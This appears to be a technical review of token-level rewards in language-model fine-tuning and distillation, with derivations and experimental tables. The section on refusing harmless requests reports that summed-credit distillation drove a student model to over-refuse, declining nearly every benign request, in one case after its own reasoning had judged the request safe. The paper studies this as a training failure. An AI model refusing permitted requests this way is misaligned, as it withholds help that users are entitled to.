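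Ming and colleagues trained five models on 5,000 mathematics problems with long solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The table shows average accuracy in percent on seven mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | SFT | One-Token Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.32 | 34.52 | 35.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.05 | 39.61 | 41.23 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.14 | 36.98 | 45.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.54 | 46.65 | 48.77 |
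| Olmo3-7B | 23.29 | 37.12 | 40.00 |

One-Token Rollout scored 8.6 points higher than SFT with Qwen3-4B, the only model that SFT made worse on average, and between 1.2 and 2.9 points higher with the others. Comparisons with the untrained models are less exact because those models received different prompts and always picked the most likely token, while the trained models sampled their answers. One-Token Rollout also did better than SFT on average in programming and general reasoning, which the training data did not cover. With Qwen3-4B, its programming average was 68.5%, against 65.6% for SFT.

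The draws add little time or memory because they need no further pass through the network. Training Qwen2.5-7B took 2 hours 7 minutes, one minute longer than SFT, and peak memory rose from 72.9 to 75.9 gigabytes.

To find out whether the penalty mattered, Ming and colleagues varied the reward for wrong tokens. The average mathematics scores were:

| Model | SFT | $\beta = -1$ | $\beta = -0.1$ | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
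|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.52 | 35.06 | 35.76 | 35.31 | 34.89 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.98 | 46.48 | 45.61 | 45.58 | 44.82 |

They conclude that penalising wrong tokens is crucial to the method's success, but their results don't support this. In mathematics, Qwen3-4B's gain over SFT was only 0.03 points smaller without the penalty than with the chosen setting. Qwen2.5-3B's gain was much smaller, and the version without a penalty achieved about two thirds of it. The penalty helped Qwen3-4B more outside mathematics, raising its general-reasoning average from 30.57% to 31.57%, but it slightly lowered Qwen2.5-3B's.

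The algebra suggests that the effects should be small. Without flattening, an equal penalty for all wrong tokens would only multiply the average update by $1-\beta$. Ming and colleagues use the optimiser AdamW, which largely cancels a constant factor because it adjusts step sizes to the typical size of the gradients. A positive reward for wrong tokens is riskier. With $\beta = 0.1$, the number of correct tokens among the draws first rose and then collapsed.

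Ming and colleagues also see their results as evidence that training on a model's own outputs helps it generalise, but their experiments don't separate this effect from that of reweighting. The average effect of the sampled tokens can be computed exactly from probabilities the program already has. A fair test would compare training on the sampled loss with training on its exact average, since any difference would come from the randomness of sampling. Ming and colleagues repeated their comparison of One-Token Rollout with SFT using DFT's dataset and training settings. One-Token Rollout scored 2.4 points higher than SFT for each of two models, but they didn't include DFT itself. No one seems to have independently replicated the One-Token Rollout results so far.

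### Changing rewards in pre-training

In December 2025, Wu and colleagues applied changed rewards to pre-training, where the model has no useful beliefs at the start. They give the correct token a reward of

$$r_{\text{pos}} = \text{sg}\left(\left(\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(x \mid s)}\right)^{(1 - \pi_\theta(x \mid s))^{\beta}}\right).$$

The symbol $\beta$ now stands for an exponent, not for the reward of a wrong token. With $\beta = 0$ the outer exponent is 1, which gives cross-entropy. A negative $\beta$ raises the reward and a positive one lowers it. Multiplying by the token's probability $p$ gives the equivalent weight on the cross-entropy loss:

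$$w = p^{\,1 - (1-p)^{\beta}}.$$

Wu and colleagues tested $\beta = -0.25$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

| Setting | Reward at $p = 0.1$ | Reward at $p = 0.9$ | Weight at $p = 0.1$ | Weight at $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy ($\beta = 0$) | 10 | 1.11 | 1 | 1 |
| $\beta = -0.25$ | 10.63 | 1.21 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 8.89 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| DFT | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

For the two tested values, the weight stays close to 1 at every probability, between about 0.81 and 1.14, and it approaches 1 as the probability approaches 0 or 1. The limit at low probability matters early in pre-training, when almost every correct token is unlikely. DFT's weight approaches zero for such tokens, so a model trained with DFT from the beginning would learn extremely slowly.

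A second change applies to wrong tokens, which earn nothing under cross-entropy. The program ranks all tokens by their current probability and treats the top 100 differently from the rest, the *tail*:

$$r_{\text{neg}}(s,a) = \begin{cases} \tilde\lambda & \text{if } a \text{ is a wrong token in the top 100,} \\ \hat\lambda & \text{if } a \text{ is a wrong token in the tail.} \end{cases}$$

One setting gives wrong tokens in the top 100 a reward of 0.1 and wrong tokens outside it (the tail) a reward of 0. The other gives the tail −0.1 and wrong tokens in the top 100 a reward of 0. Both settings change the direction of the update because they reward some wrong tokens differently from others. Without the tail penalty, the logit of a wrong token $v$ falls by $\pi(v)$. With it, the logit falls by $(1.1 - 0.1m)\,\pi(v)$ if $v$ is in the tail and by $(1 - 0.1m)\,\pi(v)$ if $v$ is in the top 100,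 where $m$ is the total probability of the tail. The penalty therefore makes the logits of tail tokens fall up to 10% faster.

Wu and colleagues trained two ordinary models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, and three *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The largest has 20 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion at a time. All five trained on 500 billion tokens of mostly general text. The 4-billion-parameter model and the two larger mixture-of-experts models then went through *mid-training* on 100 billion tokens with more reasoning material, and then reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

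The models spread their probability less evenly (lower entropy) with $\beta = -0.25$ and more evenly (higher entropy) with $\beta = 0.5$, but their ability to predict text ended up about the same. Wu and colleagues found that, for the 4- and 10-billion-parameter models, pre-training with $\beta = -0.25$ led to better results after reinforcement learning than $\beta = 0.5$ in average accuracy, majority-vote accuracy and the share of problems solved in at least one of 64 attempts. This goes against the expectation that higher entropy helps reinforcement learning because a model that tries more varied answers has more chances to find good ones. The models trained with $\beta = 0.5$ rapidly lost their entropy early in reinforcement learning, and their answers became much shorter.

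The tail penalty also did well and gave the best results for the 10-billion-parameter model. Wu and colleagues describe it as keeping entropy high among the most likely tokens while removing unlikely ones. A model can therefore be a good starting point without having low overall entropy.

Their finding seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' result that DFT, which makes a model very confident, left less room for reinforcement learning to improve it. But DFT is a much stronger change. It can reduce a token's weight almost to zero, and it favors some tokens over others more strongly as training proceeds. A weight that never exceeds 1.14 makes the distribution only slightly sharper, and in Wu and colleagues' tests the models still produced varied solutions. Sharpening may help in small amounts and do harm in large ones, but no experiment has compared the two changes in the same models.

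The smallest model shows no benefit. These are the 1-billion-parameter model's average scores on 19 tests at four points in pre-training:

| Tokens seen | $\beta = -0.25$ | Cross-entropy | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 billion | 25.40 | 25.56 | 24.91 |
| 250 billion | 28.76 | 29.03 | 28.68 |
| 375 billion | 31.01 | 29.95 | 30.22 |
| 500 billion | 31.41 | 31.55 | 31.08 |

Cross-entropy scored highest at the end of training, but at 375 billion tokens it was last, more than a point behind $\beta = -0.25$. Differences of a few tenths of a point in the final scores are too small to rank the settings. Wu and colleagues argue that the advantage of their preferred settings grows with model size. The evidence comes from a handful of models and from the group that proposed the rewards.

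Treating one token as a complete episode did suggest something new in this work, because weighting the correct token's loss can't reproduce a reward for a token that isn't in the text. The formula for the correct token, though, is a mild reweighting of cross-entropy, and the experiments can't show whether thinking of it as a reward matters.

### What a token weight cannot do

All of these methods assume that the text is worth imitating at every position, at least a little. In September 2026, Li, He and colleagues made this the basis of a criticism. If a program multiplies the cross-entropy loss by a weight $w \ge 0$, the update to the logits is

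$$w\,\big(\mathbb{1}(v = x) - \pi(v)\big).$$

The weight can shrink or enlarge this update but cannot reverse it. Suppose a worked solution contains the mistake "7 × 8 = 54". DFT will probably give "54" a small weight, because a competent model assigns it a low probability, but the update will still make "54" more likely.

Li, He and colleagues note that this argument covers only the direct effect of one token's loss on the logits at that position. Because all positions share parameters, training on other examples can still make "54" less likely, and additional loss terms can have further effects.

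They apply the criticism to DFT and similar weightings, but it also covers the penalties in the other two methods. In One-Token Rollout, let $f$ be the fraction of the 256 draws that match the text and $p$ the correct token's probability. The update to the correct token's logit is

$$f(1-p) + 0.1\,(1-f)\,p,$$

which is never negative, even if none of the draws match. In Wu and colleagues' method, the correct token earns at least 1 and no wrong token earns more than 0.1. The correct token's reward is therefore always above the average, so its logit always rises.

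Li, He and colleagues propose an alternative that is applied after fine-tuning. They first run ordinary SFT with LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. They then freeze all the weights and learn a multiplier for the contribution of the additional ones at each token and in each part of the network. A multiplier of 1 keeps the contribution as it is, 0 removes it, a negative number reverses it, and a number above 1 strengthens it. They choose the multipliers that make the model's predictions most certain. The table gives average accuracies in percent on five mathematics tests.

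| Model | SFT with LoRA | DFT | Learned multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.47 | 32.81 | 37.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.93 | 37.52 | 43.60 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.00 | 34.66 | 36.57 |

The last column is an optimistic estimate because Li, He and colleagues tried 42 ranges for the multipliers and chose the best one using the same tests they reported. This gives their method an advantage of unknown size over DFT. Reversal accounts for only part of the gain over SFT. In mathematics, multipliers between 0 and 1, which can weaken what SFT learned but not reverse it, also did better than SFT.

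The same experiments provide another independent test of DFT. In mathematics, DFT again beat SFT by a large margin for all three models. In programming, it beat SFT for the smallest model but trailed it by 1.0 point for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 5.7 points for Qwen3-4B-Base.

Choosing multipliers by certainty can strengthen harmful changes. In a simple model with one correct and one incorrect answer, Li, He and colleagues show that greater certainty strengthens helpful changes if the model already favours the correct answer, but harmful ones if it favours the incorrect answer.

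To push the model away from "54", training must give that token a reward below the average at its prefix. A program that rewards agreement with the text will never do this. The lower reward requires a judgement about the token from another source, such as a second model that assigns "56" a higher probability.

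## Teacher scores: immediate credit against summed credit

A second model can supply that judgement. In *distillation*, a *student* model learns from a *teacher*, which is usually larger or more specialised. Older forms of distillation train the student on text written by the teacher, so the prefixes are fixed data. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes a response, and the teacher then computes a probability for each token in it. According to *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 have all reported using this method or a close variant.

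Write $q(a \mid s)$ for the teacher's probability of token $a$ after prefix $s$. The token's reward is

$$r(s,a) = \text{sg}\big(\log q(a \mid s) - \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big),$$

which is positive if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. This is a local reward, but the student writes the prefixes, so each token can also affect the rewards that follow. A developer can give each token only its own reward (immediate credit) or add all the later ones (summed credit).

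### The reward at one prefix

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions depends on which of them supplies the average. *Reverse KL* averages over the student's tokens:

$$D(s) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{q(a \mid s)}.$$

*Forward KL* averages over the teacher's tokens instead, and minimising it is the same as cross-entropy training with the teacher's probabilities as soft targets. Both divergences are zero only if the student matches the teacher exactly.

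The average reward at a prefix is $-D(s)$, so raising it lowers the reverse KL. The product rule gives

$$-\nabla_\theta D(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

The second average, which comes from differentiating the reward, is zero because the average score is zero. The reward of one sampled token times its score is therefore an unbiased estimate of the direction that reduces reverse KL at that prefix, as Zhang also derives. With the implied reward of cross-entropy, by contrast, the corresponding term cancelled the entire learning signal.

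Suppose the student's probabilities for A, B and C are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the teacher's are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The average reward is then −0.70.

| Token | Reward | Logit update, reverse KL | Logit update, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.25 | −0.39 | −0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| C | 1.79 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Reverse KL raises the logit of B even though the two models already agree on its probability, because B's reward of zero is above the average.

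### Errors in the gradient of a KL estimate

Programs often estimate the divergence from the sampled token alone. Fu and colleagues mention three common estimates, known as K1, K2 and K3, from a 2020 note by John Schulman. Here, $\rho$ is the teacher's probability of the sampled token divided by the student's. The last column of the table shows the average logit update in the example if a program differentiates the estimate like any other loss.

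| Estimate | Formula | Average value | Average update for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | $-\log \rho$ | 0.70 | (0, 0, 0) |
| K2 | $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log \rho)^2$ | 0.71 | (−0.39, 0.14, 0.25) |
| K3 | $\rho - 1 - \log \rho$ | 0.70 | (−0.5, 0, 0.5) |

The exact reverse KL is 0.70, so K1 and K3 have the correct average value. But K1 produces no learning, only noise, and K3 produces the update for forward KL. K2's average value is slightly wrong, but its gradient is correct. An estimate's average value can be right when its gradient is wrong, or the reverse, because $\theta$ also affects how often the program draws each token, and differentiating the estimate for a token already drawn leaves this out.

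Using the log-ratio as a reward, with a stop-gradient, avoids the problem. Zhang warns that omitting the stop-gradient from the policy-gradient loss silently changes the objective. The same errors can affect the penalty for drifting from a reference model, which has the same form but with the reference model in place of the teacher.

Even K2 is correct only for a fixed prefix. When summed over a response, it leaves out the later divergence that a token causes, and so does the token-level drift penalty.

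### From one prefix to a whole response

The rewards in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ add up to $\log q(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The average of this total is the negative reverse KL between the two models' distributions over whole responses, and summed credit estimates its gradient. Immediate credit drops every later reward, so it is generally a biased estimate of the whole-response gradient, although it is unbiased for the next-token objective at each prefix.

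A discount factor joins the two. With $\psi_t$ again standing for the score at step $t$ and $r_k$ for the reward at step $k$, the estimator is

$$\hat g_\gamma = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k\Big)\, \psi_t.$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives immediate credit and $\gamma = 1$ gives summed credit. Zhang writes the average difference from summed credit as

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_1 - \hat g_\gamma] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \big(1 - \gamma^{\,k-t}\big)\, r_k\, \psi_t\Big].$$

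With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten tokens later keeps about 35% of its weight, and one fifty tokens later keeps about 0.5%.

Developers have used both ends of this range. Zhang describes MiniLLM (2023) as an early method that treated the reverse KL of whole responses as a policy-gradient problem and needed extra measures to control the noise. Fu and colleagues say that most current programs use immediate credit, and they cite a 2025 post by Thinking Machines Lab as one example. A program that has the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary can also compute the immediate part of the gradient exactly and sample only the later rewards, which leaves the average update unchanged.

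### How the noise grows with length

The usual argument for immediate credit is that it gives less noisy updates. Fu and colleagues support this argument with two variance bounds. Suppose no reward is larger than $B_r$ in magnitude and no score vector is longer than $B_s$. The immediate estimate adds up $T$ products of a reward and a score, so its length is at most $T B_r B_s$ and its variance is at most $T^2 B_r^2 B_s^2$. The summed estimate multiplies a total reward of up to $T B_r$ by a total score of length up to $T B_s$, so its variance is at most $T^4 B_r^2 B_s^2$. Going from 100 to 1,000 tokens multiplies the variance bound by 100 for the immediate estimate and by 10,000 for the summed estimate.

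These are worst cases, and the actual variance can grow much more slowly. For example, if the tokens did not influence one another and the average reward were not zero, the variance would grow roughly as $T$ with immediate credit and as $T^3$ with summed credit. A good baseline would reduce the $T^3$ to roughly $T^2$. Summed credit would still be noisier, but much of the gap comes from the missing baseline.

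Fu and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a point moving along a line. One task starts at +2 and has its target at −3, and the other is its mirror image. They trained a separate teacher for each task with REINFORCE, then distilled both into one student, a network of about 4,000 parameters, alternating between the tasks. The student receives the task, the position and the time, and outputs the mean and spread of a random step. They tried $\gamma$ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 with three random seeds each. To measure gradient noise, they split each batch of 64 runs into eight parts and compared the output layer's gradients across parts.

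Larger values of $\gamma$ generally gave noisier gradients. In several runs, the variance with $\gamma$ = 0.75 or 1 stayed one to several orders of magnitude higher than with smaller values. The student consistently moved towards both targets with immediate credit, but with summed credit it often drifted in the wrong direction and settled far from the target.

The experiment is consistent with the bounds, but it does not isolate the effect of noise. A larger $\gamma$ adds more rewards to each update, so some of the extra variance comes from the update's larger scale. Summed credit also changes the average direction of the update, which could by itself have harmed the student's training. Fu and colleagues also did not test summed credit in a language model.

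The teacher's scores may also become less reliable as the student's text gets longer, which is a second reason to distrust later rewards. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests this with a student of 0.6 billion parameters and a teacher of 4 billion. When the teacher continued from the student's partial solutions, its accuracy fell rapidly towards the student's as those solutions got longer. Training on only the first 30% of each response worked about as well as training on all of it, while training on only the last 30% taught the student almost nothing. All these runs used immediate credit. With summed credit, the less reliable late scores would also affect the updates for early tokens.

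Immediate credit can also fail. Fu and colleagues show a student stuck in a loop of repeated words. The teacher also assigns the next repetition a high probability, so the rewards do little to discourage it. Their remedy keeps immediate credit but compares the two models over the teacher's 32 most likely tokens instead of only the sampled one. It raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average on five mathematics tests from 36.4% with sampled tokens to 41.7%. But much of that gain may come from another source, since ignoring special tokens that the two models write differently raised the sampled-token result to 40.7% by itself.

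### A preference for future agreement

Summed credit can mislead the student even without any noise. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, show this by deriving its exact logit gradient. Let $F(s,v)$ be the reverse KL between the student's and the teacher's distributions over everything that follows once token $v$ is added to prefix $s$, and let $\bar F$ be its average over the student's choices. The update for the logit of $v$ is

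$$\pi(v)\big(r(v) - \bar r\big) - \pi(v)\big(F(s,v) - \bar F\big),$$

weighted by the probability of reaching $s$. This is the general formula for summed credit, with $-F(s,v)$ as the value of the next prefix. Immediate credit keeps only the first part.

The second part raises the logits of tokens after which the two models already agree, regardless of how likely the teacher thinks those tokens are. Strauss and colleagues call this a *future agreement bias*. They prove that summed credit gives the same update as immediate credit with a different teacher, whose probabilities are

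$$\bar q(v \mid s) \propto q(v \mid s)\, e^{-F(s,v)}.$$

The new teacher is the same as the old one only if $F(s,v)$ is equal for all tokens. Otherwise, summed credit changes the student's probabilities at a prefix even when they already match the teacher's. Early positions can settle only after later ones do, so the student tends to learn a response from back to front.

### The binary tree

Strauss and colleagues construct a task to show how much harm the bias can do. Each response is a path through a binary tree of depth $L$, where token A means left and B means right, and only the path that always goes left is correct. The teacher picks A with probability $1 - e^{-L}$ at the root and everywhere in the left half of the tree. In the right half, it picks A and B with equal probability. The student starts with equal probabilities everywhere, so it already matches the teacher after a wrong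 first token.

In a tree of depth 5 where the teacher picks A first with probability 0.993, the immediate rewards for A and B differ by 4.99, so the immediate update for A's logit is 0.25 × 4.99, or about 1.25. After A, the student diverges from the teacher by 1.81 at each of the four remaining positions, for a total of 7.24. After B, it doesn't diverge at all. The summed update is therefore 0.25 × (4.99 − 7.24), or about −0.56, which pushes the student towards B, the wrong half of the tree. The changed teacher picks A with probability 9.6%, down from 99.3%. A discount factor $\gamma$ below about 0.86 gives the summed update the correct sign.

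The problem gets worse in deeper trees, because A's advantage in immediate reward grows roughly as $L$, while the future divergence after A grows as $L^2$. If the tree is deep enough and training can adjust every logit independently, a single summed update makes the student pick B almost every time. Recovery is then extremely slow, because the updates in the left half are weighted by the probability of reaching it, and the update at the root has the tiny probability of A as a factor.

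Strauss and colleagues prove that summed credit needs at least $e^{cL^2}$ updates to reach a high success rate, while immediate credit needs at most $CL \ln L$, where $c$ and $C$ are positive constants. For a depth of 40, a step size of 1 and a target success rate of 90%, their bounds are at least $e^{100}$ (about $10^{43}$) updates for summed credit and at most 9,689 for immediate credit. Both results use exact averages, so sampling noise does not cause the difference.

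The theorem describes a task built to make the bias severe. Strauss and colleagues also trained a small transformer on a tree of depth 15. With summed credit, it first gave almost all its probability to the wrong token at the root, as predicted. It corrected this within the 300-step training run, but only after it had matched the teacher at later positions. One likely reason it recovered is that a transformer shares its parameters between prefixes and so can learn about the left half without visiting it. Its optimiser, Adam, also takes larger steps than plain gradient descent when gradients are tiny. With immediate credit, the network quickly reached the teacher's success rate.

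### Refusing harmless requests

In ordinary text, the student and the teacher agree most easily on short, formulaic responses such as refusals. After "I'm sorry, but", few continuations are plausible, whereas a helpful answer can go in many directions. Summed credit should therefore push a student towards refusing.

Strauss and colleagues tested this with 6,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful and benign requests. Half were benign, and some of these were worded like attempts to get around a model's safety training. Each prompt included an instruction to refuse if the request seemed unsafe. The student was Qwen3-1.7B and the teacher was Qwen3-8B. Another model classified each response as a refusal or not.

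The teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests. After training with summed credit, the student refused nearly all requests of both kinds, benign and harmful. Immediate credit moved the student closer to the teacher on both kinds, refusing fewer benign requests and more harmful ones. This was true for forward KL, reverse KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two.

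The problem remained when the models reasoned in a separate block of text before answering. Over-refusal began slightly later in training, but the student still ended up refusing almost every benign request, while the teacher refused 7.5%. In one response, the student concluded in its reasoning that a question about getting rid of computer viruses was safe, but then answered, "I refuse to answer."

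A second pair of models from the Gemma 3 family gave the same result, but Strauss and colleagues had to reword the prompt. With the original wording, the teacher refused 32% of benign requests and the student only 10%, so matching the teacher would have raised the student's refusal rate. With the new wording, the student started at 19.5%, above the teacher's 12%, so successful imitation could not explain a rise.

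The runs with summed credit were noisier in these experiments because they used sampled rewards without a baseline, while those with immediate credit computed the divergence exactly over the vocabulary. This noise may have made the summed runs worse, and a comparison with a strong baseline would show how much. But noise alone doesn't explain why the student in both model families moved towards refusals, which the exact gradient predicts.

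The same bias may explain the repetitive or very short responses that earlier researchers saw with summed credit. Models that have started to repeat themselves tend to continue, so the student and the teacher agree inside a loop. Immediate credit can fail to stop a loop, but summed credit may reward the student for entering one. Ending the response early also avoids disagreement, because there are no later tokens to compare.

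### When summed credit helps

The bias is useful if the formulaic response is also the better one. Strauss and colleagues gave the same Qwen3 models 6,000 arithmetic problems. The models could work each problem out in text or pass it to a calculator, and were told that working it out was preferred. The teacher called the calculator in 7.2% of its responses. With summed credit, the student learned to call it for nearly every problem and answered almost all of them correctly, outperforming the teacher. With immediate credit, the student used the calculator less and was much less accurate. Summed credit also did better with the Gemma models, where the teacher called the calculator in 1.4% of its responses.

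This is the same effect as in the refusal experiment. After the student starts a call to the calculator, it only has to write the expression in the problem, which both models do reliably. Summed credit made the student a worse imitator of the teacher in both experiments. It helped in arithmetic because the teacher used the calculator less than it should have.

In a matching version of the tree, every path that starts with B is also correct. One update with summed credit is enough to reach the required success rate. Immediate credit needs a number of updates that grows at least as $L \ln L$ with forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and at least as $\ln L$ with reverse KL. The advantage of summed credit is temporary, because its objective is still highest when the student matches the teacher, which almost always starts with A. As the student moves back towards A, its success rate can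 drop before it recovers, so a developer might have to stop training early to keep the benefit.

### The choice of divergence

Immediate credit can also be slow if the divergence is reverse KL, because the logit update contains the same factor $\pi(v)$ that makes a fixed reward of 1 slow to raise the probability of unlikely tokens. Summed credit based on reverse KL has this factor too, but forward KL avoids it.

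Strauss and colleagues tested this on 480 short Python programs that each required a library function released after the student model. On the prompts where the student initially gave the first token of the function's name a probability of at most 0.001, forward KL quickly raised that probability to the teacher's success rate. Reverse KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence were much slower, while an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL worked about as well as forward KL. Strauss and colleagues also prove that, for a token with initial probability $p$, the number of updates needed grows at least as a power of $1/p$ with reverse KL but only as $\log(1/p)$ with forward KL. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, though, the exponent of that power is only about 0.08, so the experiment is stronger evidence for forward KL's advantage than the theorem is.

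Reverse KL did better in mathematics, where the student already had some skill. The table shows percentage accuracy on 500 competition problems after training with immediate credit.

| Student | Teacher | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | 49.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 47.5 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 66.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | 64.7 | 67.0 |

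The gap was wider with the larger teacher. Strauss and colleagues suggest that forward KL trains a small student to copy reasoning it can't carry out, while reverse KL builds on tokens that are already likely under the student.

### One teacher and several teachers

Immediate and summed credit have the same optimum if the student can match a single teacher. Every divergence is then zero, including the future ones, so neither method changes the student further. If training can also adjust the student's predictions after each prefix independently, summed credit can stop only at this optimum, as long as every token has a positive probability. Nothing follows the last token, so its update is zero only when the student matches the teacher there. The future divergence at the position before it is then zero for every choice, so the student must match the teacher at that position too. The same argument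 applies back to the first token.

A student that cannot match the teacher has to balance errors at one position against errors at another, and only summed credit includes the effect of an early choice on later errors. Strauss and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad that immediate credit can produce a worse policy in this case, even in a two-step task.

Several teachers create the same kind of conflict, because no student can match all of them if they disagree. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, derive the best policy for a student that minimises a weighted average of its reverse KL from each teacher over whole responses. Let teacher $i$ have probabilities $p_i$ and weight $w_i$, with weights that add up to 1. The reward for a token is then $\log g(a \mid s) - \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where

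$$g(a \mid s) = \prod_i p_i(a \mid s)^{w_i}$$

is the weighted geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities. These means add up to less than 1 over the vocabulary unless the teachers agree. At each prefix, immediate credit leads to the policy that simply rescales them:

$$\pi_{\text{imm}}(a \mid s) = \frac{g(a \mid s)}{\sum_b g(b \mid s)}.$$

The optimum for summed credit, as Di and colleagues prove, also includes what follows:

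$$\pi_{\text{sum}}(a \mid s) = \frac{g(a \mid s)\, W(s')}{W(s)}, \qquad W(s) = \sum_a g(a \mid s)\, W(s'),$$

where $s'$ is the prefix with $a$ added and $W$ is 1 at the end of the response. The logarithm of $W(s)$ is the largest average total reward that any policy can obtain from $s$ onwards. With one teacher, $W$ is 1 at every prefix, so the future is equally good after every token and the two formulas agree. With several, $W$ is smaller at prefixes that lead to more disagreement between the teachers.

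Di and colleagues give an example with two tokens, a and b. An expert teacher with weight 0.9 picks the correct first token, a, with probability 0.99. After a, it picks a again with probability 0.99 at every position, and after b it picks evenly. A second teacher, with weight 0.1, always picks evenly. The formulas give these probabilities for a as the first token:

| Response length in tokens | Immediate credit | Summed credit |
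|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 40 | 98.4% | 84.5% |
| 68 | 98.4% | 48.7% |
| 100 | 98.4% | 11.4% |

The teachers agree completely after b and disagree slightly at every position after a. Over a long response, these small disagreements outweigh the expert's strong preference for a. With a single teacher that the student can match, the preference for future agreement disappears once the student matches it. In this example, that preference is part of the optimum, so further training will not remove it.

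The same thing can happen with only one outside teacher if training also penalises drift from the initial student. Di and colleagues suggest treating the initial student as an additional teacher. If its predictions differ from the outside teacher's more after some tokens than after others, immediate and summed credit generally lead to different final policies.

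## Rewards that arrive at the end of a response

A teacher model can score every token, but an answer key or a set of unit tests produces one number for the finished response, the final reward $R$. Training programs usually assign all of $R$ to the last token, so training with one-token episodes can improve only the choice of that token.

### Three tokens and one reward

When the only reward comes at step $T$, the return-to-go at step $t$ is $\gamma^{T-t}R$. With $\gamma = 1$ it equals $R$ at every step, so the update for a sequence of steps is

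$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\, \psi_t = R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \psi_t = R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\psi_t$ is again the score at step $t$. The right-hand side is the update for treating the whole response as one action. The two are equal for every sampled response, not just on average. One-token episodes correspond to $\gamma = 0$, which leaves only $R\,\psi_T$. A value slightly below 1 also breaks the equality. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a token 500 steps before the end keeps less than 1% of the reward.

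Suppose a model writes three tokens, each A or B, and the answer is correct if the first and third are both A. The second token is filler. Each position has its own logit for A, which doesn't depend on the earlier tokens. A starts with probability 0.5 at every position, so a quarter of the responses are correct initially. The table shows the updates to the three logits.

| Response | Probability | Final reward | One action, or three steps with $\gamma = 1$ | Three one-token episodes |
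|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.125 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| ABA | 0.125 | 1 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| The other six | 0.75 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Average | | | (0.125, 0, 0.125) | (0, 0, 0.125) |

A model trained on one-token episodes learns to end its response with A but never learns to start with A, so its success rate stops at 50%. Training on the whole response can raise the success rate to 100%.

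### Giving every token the final reward

The simplest fix multiplies every token's score by $R$, usually after subtracting a baseline from $R$. It doesn't require estimating what each token contributed. The updates are correct on average, but individual ones are often wrong. If the baseline is the average reward of 0.25, each token in the failed response AAB gets a credit of −0.25, including the correct first A. The model still learns to start with A, because half of the responses that start with A succeed and none of those that start with B do.

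Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR*, rewrite the average update for rewards of 0 or 1. Let $J$ be the success rate on a prompt, and let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the average gradients of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over correct and incorrect responses. Then

$$\nabla_\theta J = J(1-J)\,(g^+ - g^-).$$

For the first logit in the example, $g^+$ is 0.5 and $g^-$ is −1/6, so the gradient is 0.1875 × 0.667 = 0.125, as in the table. The factor $J(1-J)$ has the same form as the factor $p(1-p)$ for a single rewarded token, and the same drawback, since it is only about 0.001 at a success rate of 0.1%. GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question, also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which raises the factor to about 0.03.

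The variance of this update can also grow with the square of the response's length. Jang explains that the variance for a response of $T$ tokens includes $T$ variance terms and $T(T-1)/2$ covariance terms.

Experiments suggest that the coarse signal makes training less effective. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) adds token rewards derived from a model that scores intermediate reasoning steps. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, GRPO alone raised average accuracy by 1.6 points, and GRPO with the token rewards raised it by 8.4. But the second method also uses information from the step-scoring model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distributing credit differently.

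### The trajectory policy gradient theorem

A reward given at the end of a response may be the total of unknown rewards for individual tokens. In *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, He, Xia and colleagues (2025) ask whether training on only the total loses anything in that case. Their *trajectory policy gradient theorem* gives conditions under which the average update is the same as it would be with the true token rewards.

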